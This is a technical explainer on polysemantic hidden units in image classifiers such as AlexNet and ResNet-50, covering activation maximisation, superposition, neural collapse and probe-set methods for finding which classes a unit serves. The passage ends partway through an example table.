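# Polysemantic hidden units and the synthesis of class-representative images from deep classifiers

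## Hidden units, class scores and images made by optimisation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, each of which is the activation of a hidden unit, or neuron, for that image. Since 2009, researchers have studied hidden units by keeping the network fixed and changing an image step by step to increase a unit's activation. They also use this method to increase a class score, hoping to produce a class-representative image, which shows what the classifier has learned that class looks like.

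Hidden units are harder to interpret this way, because a unit near the output often responds to several classes. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found a unit whose most strongly activating images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. An image that activates this unit need not show a turtle, even if the unit was chosen because it responds to turtles. An image that raises the class score for turtles might also do so with blue water rather than a shell.

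### From pixels to class scores

Many of the experiments on synthesised images use AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, or its near-copy CaffeNet. Both sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters AlexNet as 150,528 numbers and first passes through five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums from one grid form a feature map, with large values wherever the pattern in the weights occurs. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier ones, so the patterns they detect progress from edges towards parts of objects.

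Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit reads every unit of the layer before. The first two, fc6 and fc7, hold 4,096 hidden units each; the last, fc8, has 1,000 outputs, one per class. That makes fc7 the penultimate layer, the last layer of hidden units before the class scores. Write $h_j$ for the activation of its unit $j$. The score of class $c$, also called its logit, is then

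$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, h_j + b_c$$

where $w_{cj}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant that does not depend on the image. The product $w_{cj} h_j$ is the unit's contribution to the class.

As an invented example, suppose a unit has activation 6 on a photograph and weights of 0.5 to "hummingbird", 0.4 to "bee" and −0.3 to "fireboat". It adds 3.0 to the hummingbird score and 2.4 to the bee score, and subtracts 1.8 from the fireboat score. The activation $h_j$ is the same in all 1,000 sums, so any change to the image that raises it also raises the unit's contribution to every class score for which its weight is positive. This is why shared units cause difficulty. A unit in fc6 has no single weight to a class because it affects the class scores only through fc7.

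Newer networks end differently. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, whose last convolutional stage produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 values. The network averages each map into one number, an operation that *Network In Network* (2013) proposed as a replacement for fully connected layers. A single fully connected layer with 1,000 outputs then takes the resulting vector as input. ResNet-50 therefore has no hidden fully connected layer, but its pooled vector takes the place of fc7, and the score formula still holds with 2,048 units instead of 4,096. Averaging discards position, so an image can raise a pooled unit's value by repeating a pattern across the picture or by showing it strongly in one place.

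A final operation, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The class probabilities $P_c$ are all positive and add up to one, so each depends on all 1,000 class scores. A class score depends only on its own sum.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training adjusts the weights while the images stay as they are. Activation maximisation does the opposite. It looks for the image

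$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,h_j(x) - R(x)\,\big]$$

where $R$ is the prior, a penalty that grows as the image departs from what natural images look like. To make an image for a class, one puts $z_c$ in place of $h_j$. The target can also be a group of units: in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) it is the summed activation of the units that contribute to a prediction. The use of such images to learn what a unit responds to goes by the name of feature visualisation.

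In their survey of the field, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the usual procedure, gradient ascent. One step runs as follows. The current image $x_t$, at first random noise, goes through the network, which yields a value for $h_j$. A backward pass then computes the gradient: for each of the 150,528 input numbers, how fast $h_j$ would rise if that number rose a little. The image moves a short way in that direction and a short way towards a lower penalty:

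$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial h_j(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are chosen by trial and error. The loop stops when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps. Because the problem is not convex, the procedure finds a local maximum, which may not be the global maximum.

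The method has changed little since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same bare objective and update rule. *SALVE* (2025) again starts from random noise, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies small random shifts, rotations and rescalings to the image at every step.

Without $R$, the activation still climbs but the image is useless. Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and optimised it for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. The network classed the result as a bell pepper, but no person would recognise it as anything. Olah and colleagues got noise and fine repetitive patterns even with a carefully tuned step size. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that optimising without $R$ often produces the same high-frequency artefacts when the target is a direction across a whole layer's activations rather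 than one unit.

Part of the reason is the number of pixel values. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the activation changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at input number $i$. Suppose the gradients average 0.001 in size and every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation. The viewer sees almost no change, yet the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Many tiny changes like these raise the activation faster than gradually forming a pepper does. Training does not prevent this, because it fits the network to photographs and leaves its behaviour on other patterns of pixels largely unconstrained. The architecture seems to make the problem worse. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they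 say they do not fully understand the effect.

Adversarial examples are closely related to these images, but the optimisation starts from a real photograph. A slight change to a photograph of a school bus, for instance, is enough for the network to label it "ostrich". Priors against such solutions range from a smoothness penalty to a full generative model of images. Any legible result therefore depends on $R$ as well as on the unit, which is important when the picture is used as evidence.

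### Class score or class probability

An image of a class can be synthesised by maximising either the class score $z_c$ or the class probability $P_c$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) were among the first to synthesise class images from an ImageNet classifier. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximised the class score minus a penalty on the squared pixel values. They avoided the probability because it can rise when the scores of other classes fall. For example, if three classes have scores of 5, 4 and 3, the first has a probability of about 67%. If the other two scores fall to 0, that probability rises to about 99%, even though the first score is still 5 and the image may contain no more of the class than before. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and found the images less distinct.

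Olah and colleagues likewise got better-looking images from class scores, but they mention a rival explanation: the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The gradients make both accounts plausible. For the logarithm of the probability,

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

so each step raises the target score and also lowers the rivals, most of all those with a high probability at the moment. The gradient of $P_c$ itself is this expression times $P_c$, and in a noise image $P_c$ may be close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to climb. Working with logarithms removes that factor. Olah and colleagues tried a reformulation of this kind and saw no improvement over raw probabilities, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. All of this rests on people looking at pictures, however, and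 on the choice of prior: with a strong generative model as $R$, Olah and colleagues regard the probability as a perfectly good target.

The class score also has a weakness, because it ignores the other classes. Maximising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to raise the score for the similar-looking "impala" too, sometimes above the hartebeest's own. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the softmax probability or its logarithm to produce images that show what is particular to one class. Unlike the class score, this probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. Someone who starts from a hidden unit shared by several classes and wants an image of only one of them must also choose between the score and the probability.

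### Many looks of one class, many classes in one unit

Even an output unit, which represents a single class by design, responds to images that look very different from one another. In their 2016 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters by their fc7 activations and averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre. They then started activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise. For the bell pepper output, this produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Each distinct type of image that excites the same unit is a facet. They argue that without a separate start for each facet, different regions of the image can come to show different facets, so the result mixes colours and parts that do not belong together.

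Nguyen and colleagues applied the same procedure to hidden units, using the 1,000 validation images that excited each unit most, and the facets no longer stayed within a class. The picture for the fc6 unit with the turtles and divers looked like a blend of the two. They suggest calling it a "something underwater" unit, and leave open whether their clusters may have been impure or the unit may truly serve several classes at once. Two other methods for tracing an activation back to the pixels did not settle the question.

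Olah and colleagues found a clearer case of mixture in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, where one unit responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several kinds of content with no evident common feature. The underwater unit is a doubtful case by that standard because water is a common feature, and whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends partly on how inventive the observer is in finding one. The distinction hardly matters for the synthesis, because maximising a shared unit does not determine which class to draw, whether the unit is shared for lack of room or because "underwater" is useful to many classes.

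Output units are not perfectly specific to their classes either. Some of the "grocery store" images that Nguyen and colleagues synthesised showed rows of produce, and the network's top label was "custard apple" for one of them and "fig" for another.

### Core and spurious features

A high score for the right class doesn't show which features of the image produced it. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object named by the class, and spurious if it is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it. For the class "hummingbird", the beak is a core feature and a bird feeder is a spurious one. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, checked the training photographs for this class and found a feeder visible in 15% of them and part of one in another 15%. They then collected photographs of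 feeders without hummingbirds, which four ImageNet classifiers still labelled "hummingbird".

Neuhaus and colleagues use "spurious" more narrowly than Singla and Feizi. They call a feature that merely accompanies the object "correlated", and call it spurious only if the classifier learns it, and harmful if it alone can make the classifier predict the class. Singla and Feizi's wider sense is more convenient for judging a synthesised picture, because a viewer can see that a feeder is not part of a bird without knowing how much the classifier relies on it.

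The score formula adds up the units' contributions, so a contribution of 3.0 from a unit that responds to beaks raises the hummingbird score as much as 3.0 from a unit that responds to feeders. Telling the two apart therefore requires a separate check. When Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised an image for a combination of penultimate units that adds to the hummingbird score, the image showed a feeder and no bird.

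The first step in making a class-representative image from a shared unit is to choose the unit. The simplest choice is one in the penultimate layer, because its weights connect directly to the class scores. The next step is to find out which classes the unit supports. If these are hummingbirds and bees, and the goal is an image of a hummingbird, the synthesis has to raise the unit's activation under a class constraint, a term or condition that also requires a high score for "hummingbird". The finished image then needs a test of whether that score came from the bird or from a feeder shown with it.

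## Why one hidden unit responds to several classes

Researchers came across shared units in image classifiers while looking for something else. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, name two works as perhaps the first to point out units with several unrelated meanings. One is the 2017 article by Olah and colleagues that showed the unit that responds to both cat faces and car bodies. The other is the supplement to the 2016 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who wanted to show the different ways a single class can look and found units with mixed meanings when they applied the same procedure to hidden units.

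### Ten pictures of one unit

For a unit in fc6, the procedure takes the 1,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that excite the unit most and sorts them into ten clusters in four steps:

1. Record the activations of all 4,096 units in the layer for each image.
2. Compress the 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most.
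3. Lay the images out on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that places images with similar activations close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until the assignment stops changing.

As with the class outputs, activation maximisation then starts from the average of the 15 images nearest each centre. Averages of 15 images gave better pictures than single images or averages of 50, 100 or 200. For units in the first two layers, the pictures hardly differed. From the third layer on, they showed different poses and colours, then different numbers of objects, and in higher layers quite different objects.

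The pictures were different in fc6 and fc7. The clusters of the "something underwater" unit, number 22 in fc6, contained bells, human faces and trucks as well as divers and sea animals. The optimisation kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from an average of faces or of cars. For another unit, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. For some units, the optimisation did converge on one recognisable thing, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

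The class outputs in fc8 mixed classes less than the hidden units did. The "restaurant" output gave images of interiors by day and by night and close-ups of plates of food, all of which belong to restaurants. The "ostrich" output also responded strongly to photographs of leopards and lizards, but optimisation starting from an average image of wild dogs, cows and giraffes still produced ostriches.

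The bells and trucks are weak evidence that the unit responds to several classes. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so any 1,000 of them come from at least 20 classes, and even a unit devoted to one class would have 950 images of other things in its clusters. The turtles, divers, whales and sharks are stronger evidence, because they were among the top 15 images, and a single class could have filled all those places. The agreement between the ten pictures is also weak evidence by itself, since Nguyen and colleagues note that Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that different random starts usually end in the same image. The fc6 unit differs from the ostrich output in that its pictures consistently show a blend rather than an ostrich.

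Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which they regard as compatible. The clusters may be impure, in which case more clusters or a different objective might separate the turtles from the divers. The unit may also serve several classes, perhaps by representing an abstract concept that helps the network to recognise many classes.

To decide between these, they traced the unit's activation back to the pixels with two methods. Deconvolution projects the activation backwards through the layers to form an image, which in this case was too noisy to read. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation among the units below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. Its maps picked out the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. These maps are consistent with the unit detecting several objects,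 detecting curves in the rough shape of goggles, or meaning little apart from the rest of its layer. Each map shows which pixels mattered in one photograph, but not what the marked pixels in different photographs have in common, which was the point in dispute.

Later examples are harder to explain by a hidden theme. Black and colleagues show a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such units from the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, which Dreyer and colleagues studied in 2024. Unit 1929 responds to lipstick and wild boars, unit 696 to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and unit 1506 to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The training loss does not rule out such units. At least four causes could produce them, and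 several may act on the same unit.

### What the training loss does to a hidden unit

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log P_t$, where $t$ is the correct class of the image. Its derivative with respect to a class score is $P_c - y_c$, with $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A penultimate unit enters every class score through its weight $w_{cj}$, so by the chain rule

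$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \sum_c w_{cj}\,(P_c - y_c) = \sum_c P_c\, w_{cj} - w_{tj}$$

The last expression is the average of the unit's weights to all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability, minus the weight to the correct class. If the weight to the correct class exceeds the average, the derivative is negative, and training adjusts the earlier layers to increase the unit's activation on this image. The same happens for every class whose weight is above the average, and there can be several such classes.

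A constructed network with two hidden units and three classes shows this in numbers. Images of class A produce the activations (1, 0), images of B produce (0, 1), and images of C produce (1, 1). The class scores are

$$z_A = h_1 - h_2, \qquad z_B = h_2 - h_1, \qquad z_C = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

| Image | $h_1, h_2$ | $z_A$ | $z_B$ | $z_C$ | Probability of correct class | Gradient at $h_1$ | Gradient at $h_2$ |
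|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.18 | +0.67 |
| B | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.67 | −0.18 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

The network classifies all three correctly, and unit 1 contributes +1 to A's score on images of A and +1 to C's score on images of C. On an image of A, the weighted average of unit 1's weights is 0.67 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.82. Subtracting its weight to A, which is 1, gives a gradient of −0.18. Training raises unit 1 on A and C and lowers it on B. In AlexNet and most later image classifiers, each hidden unit passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so unit 1 is already at its minimum on B.

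The same derivative explains why class outputs are purer than hidden units. For the output of class $c$ it is $P_c - y_c$, which is negative only on images of that class, so training pushes the ostrich output up on ostriches and down on everything else. But the downward push equals the probability of "ostrich", which is close to zero on any leopard photograph where the leopard score is well ahead. A fairly high ostrich score on leopards therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, which may be why the ostrich output responded to them.

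This derivation holds for any classifier with this loss and a linear last layer. It allows classes to share a unit but does not require it. The two-unit network could also classify all three classes correctly without sharing unit 1. If images of C produced (0, 0) and the score of C were $\tfrac{1}{2} - h_1 - h_2$, unit 1 would serve A alone. The derivation therefore does not explain why training so often ends in the shared arrangement.

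### An attribute that several classes have in common

The most straightforward explanation is that the classes share visual features. If A is "shark", B is "ballplayer" and C is "scuba diver", then unit 1 responds to water, unit 2 responds to people, and both respond to scuba divers. Sharing features this way requires fewer units. Ten attributes that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations, enough to distinguish all the ImageNet classes, whereas one unit per class takes 1,000 units. Sharing should also help with unfamiliar photographs, since a unit that has learned to detect water from photographs of sharks doesn't have to learn it again from photographs of divers.

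Nguyen and colleagues leaned towards this explanation for the fc6 pictures, which they thought probably came from units that encode abstract concepts present in many classes. A floppy-ear detector is a more ordinary case, since it would naturally respond to every floppy-eared breed of dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives it as an example of a feature that may matter a great deal to an ImageNet classifier, because so much of the classifier's task is telling dogs apart.

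The account does not easily explain unit 22's other images, since trucks and bells are not underwater. Replacing "underwater" with "a curved outline like goggles" covers all of them, but the account is hard to refute if an observer can respond to each exception by looking for a more general attribute. In ResNet-50's unit 1506, clock faces and combination locks share a round dial with marks around it. The birds have no obvious attribute in common with them, so resemblance may explain only two of the unit's three meanings.

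### More features than units

Lipstick and wild boars have no evident attribute in common, and the best-known explanation for such pairs is superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, which the layer represents as a direction. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the layer's activations are

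$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

A layer of $m$ units can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. The number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$, but using them to represent features causes interference, which means that whenever one feature is present, the others seem slightly present too.

Whether it is better for two features to share a unit or for one to have it alone depends on how rare the features are. Suppose the first feature enters the unit with weight 1 and the second with weight −1. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the unit's value by that feature's weight and replaces a negative result with zero. When only one feature is present, the unit's value is 1 or −1, and the network correctly reads back which feature it is. When both are present, they cancel, and the network misses both. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of images, this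 happens in one image in 10,000, whereas a unit devoted to the first feature would miss the second in one image in 100.

The ReLU in the read-out makes this work. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as two features that share one dimension become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variation in both, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

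Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone produces such solutions. They trained small networks to compress a list of synthetic features into a few hidden units and reconstruct it, with a loss that weighted the features by importance. With five features and two units, when all features were common, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored four of them, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had units, however rare the features were.

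An opposed pair of features cannot share one unit of AlexNet's fc7, because a ReLU unit's output is never negative. Black and colleagues describe a form of sharing that works with ReLU units, in which one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If a later ReLU unit adds the two outputs and subtracts 1, a wheel gives 1, while a cat ear alone or a dog nose alone gives 0. A photograph with both a cat ear and a dog nose would also give 1, even with no wheel in it. The score of class C in the two-unit network has the same form, $h_1 + h_2 - 1$. That network can therefore be described as representing either two attributes, one of which A and C share, or three class features in a two-dimensional space.

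Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share. They measure the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, its capacity, as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and the capacities in a layer add up to at most the number of units. If A, B and C in the constructed network count as three features, A and B have capacity 1/2 each and C has 2/3. In a toy model with squared activations they then solved for the allocation with the lowest loss. Features whose importance $v$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ get a dimension each. Features well below the threshold get nothing. In between, where

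$$\frac{2}{k-1}\,\lambda < v < \lambda,$$

features share. Here $k$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, which is high for features that are usually absent. For a feature that is zero in 99% of inputs and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, $k$ is 100, and sharing extends down to about 2% of the threshold. For one that is present half the time, $k$ is 2, and features never share at all.

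ImageNet seems to suit superposition, since most things in its photographs appear in only a small fraction of them. Superposition also predicts that features sharing a unit should seldom occur together, because interference does harm when they do. Lipstick and wild boars rarely appear in the same photograph, and neither do hedge mazes and toy terriers. Turtles and divers are more likely to appear together, since both are found in photographs of reefs, which is another reason to suspect that unit 22 responds to an attribute they share.

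The direct evidence, however, comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The explanation is harder to apply to the penultimate layer, which has more units than there are classes. For 1,000 classes, CaffeNet has 4,096 units in fc7 and ResNet-50 has 2,048. Such a layer would run short of units only if it also represented thousands of parts, textures, poses and backgrounds. That is plausible, but nobody has a list of a classifier's features to check it against.

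### Features that do not line up with units

A unit can also respond to several features even when the layer has enough units to give each feature its own. A feature is a direction in the layer's activation space, and that direction need not line up with the axis of any one unit. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, each unit responds to both features. Scherlis and colleagues mention this case but do not pursue it. Shi and colleagues also distinguish it from superposition, which they define by overlap between feature directions rather than by how single units behave. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* goes further and treats polysemantic units as a consequence of elementary linear algebra, since the same vector has different coordinates in different bases and the axes of the units are only one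 basis.

The best evidence on this point from image classifiers concerns how whole classes are arranged. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and continued after the networks had fitted practically all the training images. They observed a pattern they called neural collapse, in which the penultimate activations of all the images in a class converge towards their average, the class mean. Measured from the average over all classes, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible for that number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/999, so they are almost perpendicular. The weights for each class come to point in the same direction as its class mean,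 and the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

This arrangement, as Papyan and colleagues define it, fixes the angles between the classes but allows any rotation, and the rotation affects which classes a single unit responds to. For example, suppose three class means lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and unit 1 measures horizontal position. If the means are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, unit 1 has values of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 relative to its average, so it is high for only one class. If the whole arrangement is rotated by 60 degrees, the values become 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and the unit is high for two classes. The weights rotate with the means, so every class score stays the same.

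With 1,000 classes, too, an orientation exists in which 1,000 units serve one class each and the rest stay constant. But in a randomly chosen orientation, a typical unit is above its average activation on about half the classes. The loss on the class scores does not favor either orientation. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) supports the view that the geometry does not depend on the details of the network by showing that the collapse also appears in a simplified model where the penultimate activations are free variables rather than outputs of earlier layers.

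The ReLU can favour the axes because it acts on each unit separately. Rotating the activations of the constructed two-unit network by 45 degrees, so that the new units hold $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$, does not change the class scores if the weights are rotated to match. But an image of A now gives the second unit the value −0.71, which a ReLU turns into 0, and A, B and C then tie. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such an operation has a privileged basis, meaning that the operation favours features lining up with units but does not force it. Adding 1 to the second unit before the ReLU and correcting for it in the constants of the class scores would restore the scores and leave the features as mixed as before.

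The incentive seems to have some effect in real classifiers. Many units in the early layers of InceptionV1 correspond clearly to single features, such as curves, and such units would be very rare if orientation were purely arbitrary. The effect is less clear in the penultimate layer. Papyan and colleagues measured lengths and angles rather than the behaviour of single units, so their results show that the class geometry allows sharing, but not how much sharing training produces. They also trained without data augmentation (the usual random cropping and flipping of training images) and counted the late phase on ImageNet as beginning at 99.6% training accuracy. A classifier that stops training well below that accuracy may not have collapsed to the same degree.

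### Chance at initialisation

Training starts from random weights, so every unit initially responds slightly more to some classes than to others. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper, argues from theory and experiments that this can be enough to make a unit polysemantic. Two unrelated features may happen to start on the same unit, and training then strengthens the overlap, even when the layer has enough units for every feature to have its own. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity and presents it as a cause in addition to superposition.

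In a classifier the strengthening works through the weights as well as the activations. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{cj}} = (P_c - y_c)\, h_j$$

so a unit that is active on images of a class gains weight to that class, and a larger weight in turn makes training raise the unit on those images. In the two-unit network, adding up this derivative over one image of each class gives −0.12 for unit 1's weight to A, −0.18 for its weight to C and +0.30 for its weight to B. Both positive weights go on growing and the negative one goes on falling. Once the network has begun to use unit 1 for A and C, training has no reason to look for the arrangement in which the unit serves A alone.

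*What Causes Polysemanticity?* lists regularisation and noise in the units among the possible causes of such overlaps. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights or activations, can cause them by concentrating each feature in fewer units. A penalty proportional to the size of an activation reduces strong and weak activations by the same amount, so the weak ones reach zero first. A feature that was initially spread over many units can then end up on the one that responded to it slightly more strongly than the rest. If that unit also responded most strongly to another feature, it can end up representing both.

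A rough calculation shows that classes can share a hidden unit even when there are more units than classes. Suppose each of 1,000 classes starts out most closely tied to one of fc7's 4,096 units, chosen at random. Any two classes then share a unit with probability 1/4,096, so about 122 of the 499,500 pairs of classes would share one. With ResNet-50's 2,048 units, the figure is about 244. These figures are not predictions for a real network, where each class draws on many units, similar classes are not assigned to units independently, and training may undo some of the overlaps.

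No one has measured what share of the polysemantic units in a trained image classifier arise by chance, or what share arise from each of the other causes. Training the same architecture from several random starts would give some indication. Units for a useful shared attribute should appear each time, and Elhage and colleagues list as an established observation that different networks contain analogous units for the same properties. If a pairing like lipstick and wild boars arose by chance, other pairings should replace it. But this could also happen under superposition, since a network with too few units for its features has many ways to pair features that rarely occur together.

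Someone who wants a picture of one class from a single trained network most needs to know whether the classes that excite a unit share an attribute or have unrelated contents. If a unit responds separately to lipstick and to boars, a picture of lipstick alone can excite it fully. If it responds to the water that turtle and diver pictures share, a picture of empty water may excite it just as well, and other units have to supply whatever distinguishes the turtle from the diver.

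## Finding which classes a unit serves

To find out which classes a unit serves, one runs a set of labelled photographs through the network and records the unit's activation on each. Researchers call this a probe set, and for an ImageNet classifier it is usually the 50,000 validation images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the images by the unit's activation and count the classes near the top.
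2. Average the activation over all the images of each class.
3. Multiply the activation by the unit's weight to each class.
4. Cluster the top images to see whether they fall into separate groups.
5. Change the unit's activation and see how the class probabilities respond.

A class can lead at one step and drop out at the next, so looking at the top images is only a start.

### Counting classes among the top images

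*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the count. Zhou and colleagues asked people to label the 60 images that activated a unit most. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit had a precision of 0.83, and any unit above 0.75 qualified as an object detector. Gale and colleagues used the class labels instead of human raters. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) refines the count by giving more weight to images with higher activations. It then lists the smallest set of classes that covers a chosen share of the total, which provides convenient candidates for the later steps.

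The images that activate a unit most strongly are a small and unusual sample. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's loss and accuracy changed on every validation image. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of a unit's total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top 5,000 for 31%. Unit 136 in the last stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a short list of top images could miss the animals.

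The top 100 images matter more than others, since they are only 0.2% of the set. They are also the best guide to what activation maximisation will produce, because it pushes the unit to the top of its range or beyond. But to learn which classes depend on the unit, one should also look at images from the middle of the range.

A class that is missing from the probe set cannot appear in the list. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 200 classes. If a unit serves two classes picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000, the chance that both are among those 200 is about 4%. If only one is, the unit may appear to have a single meaning.

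A probe set can also be too broad for the classifier being studied. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) examines a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images of ten types of land, using a probe set that also included everyday photographs. Its automatic method named 41.65% of the units in the last stage "fishing". Removing all of these units left the accuracy on each of the ten classes unchanged to two decimal places, while removing the 29.74% named "pink" or "purple" cut the average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%. Most likely, the fishing units hardly respond to satellite images and got their name from the everyday photographs.

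Bai and colleagues also check whether a unit's name merely reflects coincidences in the probe set. They use a text-to-image model to generate ten new pictures for each of five candidate names, then compare the names by how strongly their pictures activate the unit. The same method can supply pictures of a class that the probe set lacks.

### Averaging over each class

Class averages use every image, but they can mislead too. A common index compares the mean activation $\mu_A$ on class A with the mean $\mu_{\neg A}$ on everything else:

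$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Gale and colleagues computed class selectivity scores for AlexNet, using the 721,536 training images that the network classified correctly. Unit 31 in fc7 scored 0.94, so its average activation on one class was about 32 times its average on the rest. Yet no class supplied more than 11% of the 60 images that activated it most. This can happen when a unit doesn't activate on most images. Its average over the other 999 classes is close to zero, but those classes contain so many images that a small fraction with strong activations can fill most of the top 60.

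They recommend two measures from signal detection instead. The hit rate is the share of a class's images that activate the unit above some threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Even a unit with a low false-alarm rate can respond to many images from other classes. If a threshold lets through 80% of hummingbird photographs and 5% of the others, 40 hummingbirds and about 2,500 other images in the validation set exceed it. The most selective units that Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both.

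It also helps to record how often each class activates the unit, since a mean activation of 3 could come from every image at 3 or from half the images at 6 and half at 0. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) tabulates these frequencies for a network with nearly binary units, and reports one unit that separates animals from artefacts and another that separates dogs from birds, fishes and reptiles. Grouping the class names by kind makes the first unit's pattern obvious, whereas in an ungrouped list the unit would appear to serve hundreds of unrelated classes.

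### From activation to contribution

A high average does not mean that the classifier uses the unit to recognise the class. Suppose the invented unit from earlier, with its weights to "hummingbird", "bee" and "fireboat", responds to red flowers. The table adds three classes, including "jacamar", a tropical bird with a long bill.

| Class | Mean activation on its images | Weight | Mean contribution to its score | Contribution at activation 20 |
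|---|---|---|---|---|
| hummingbird | 6.0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| greenhouse | 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| bee | 5.0 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| vase | 4.5 | −0.20 | −0.90 | −4.0 |
| jacamar | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 12.0 |
| fireboat | 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −6.0 |

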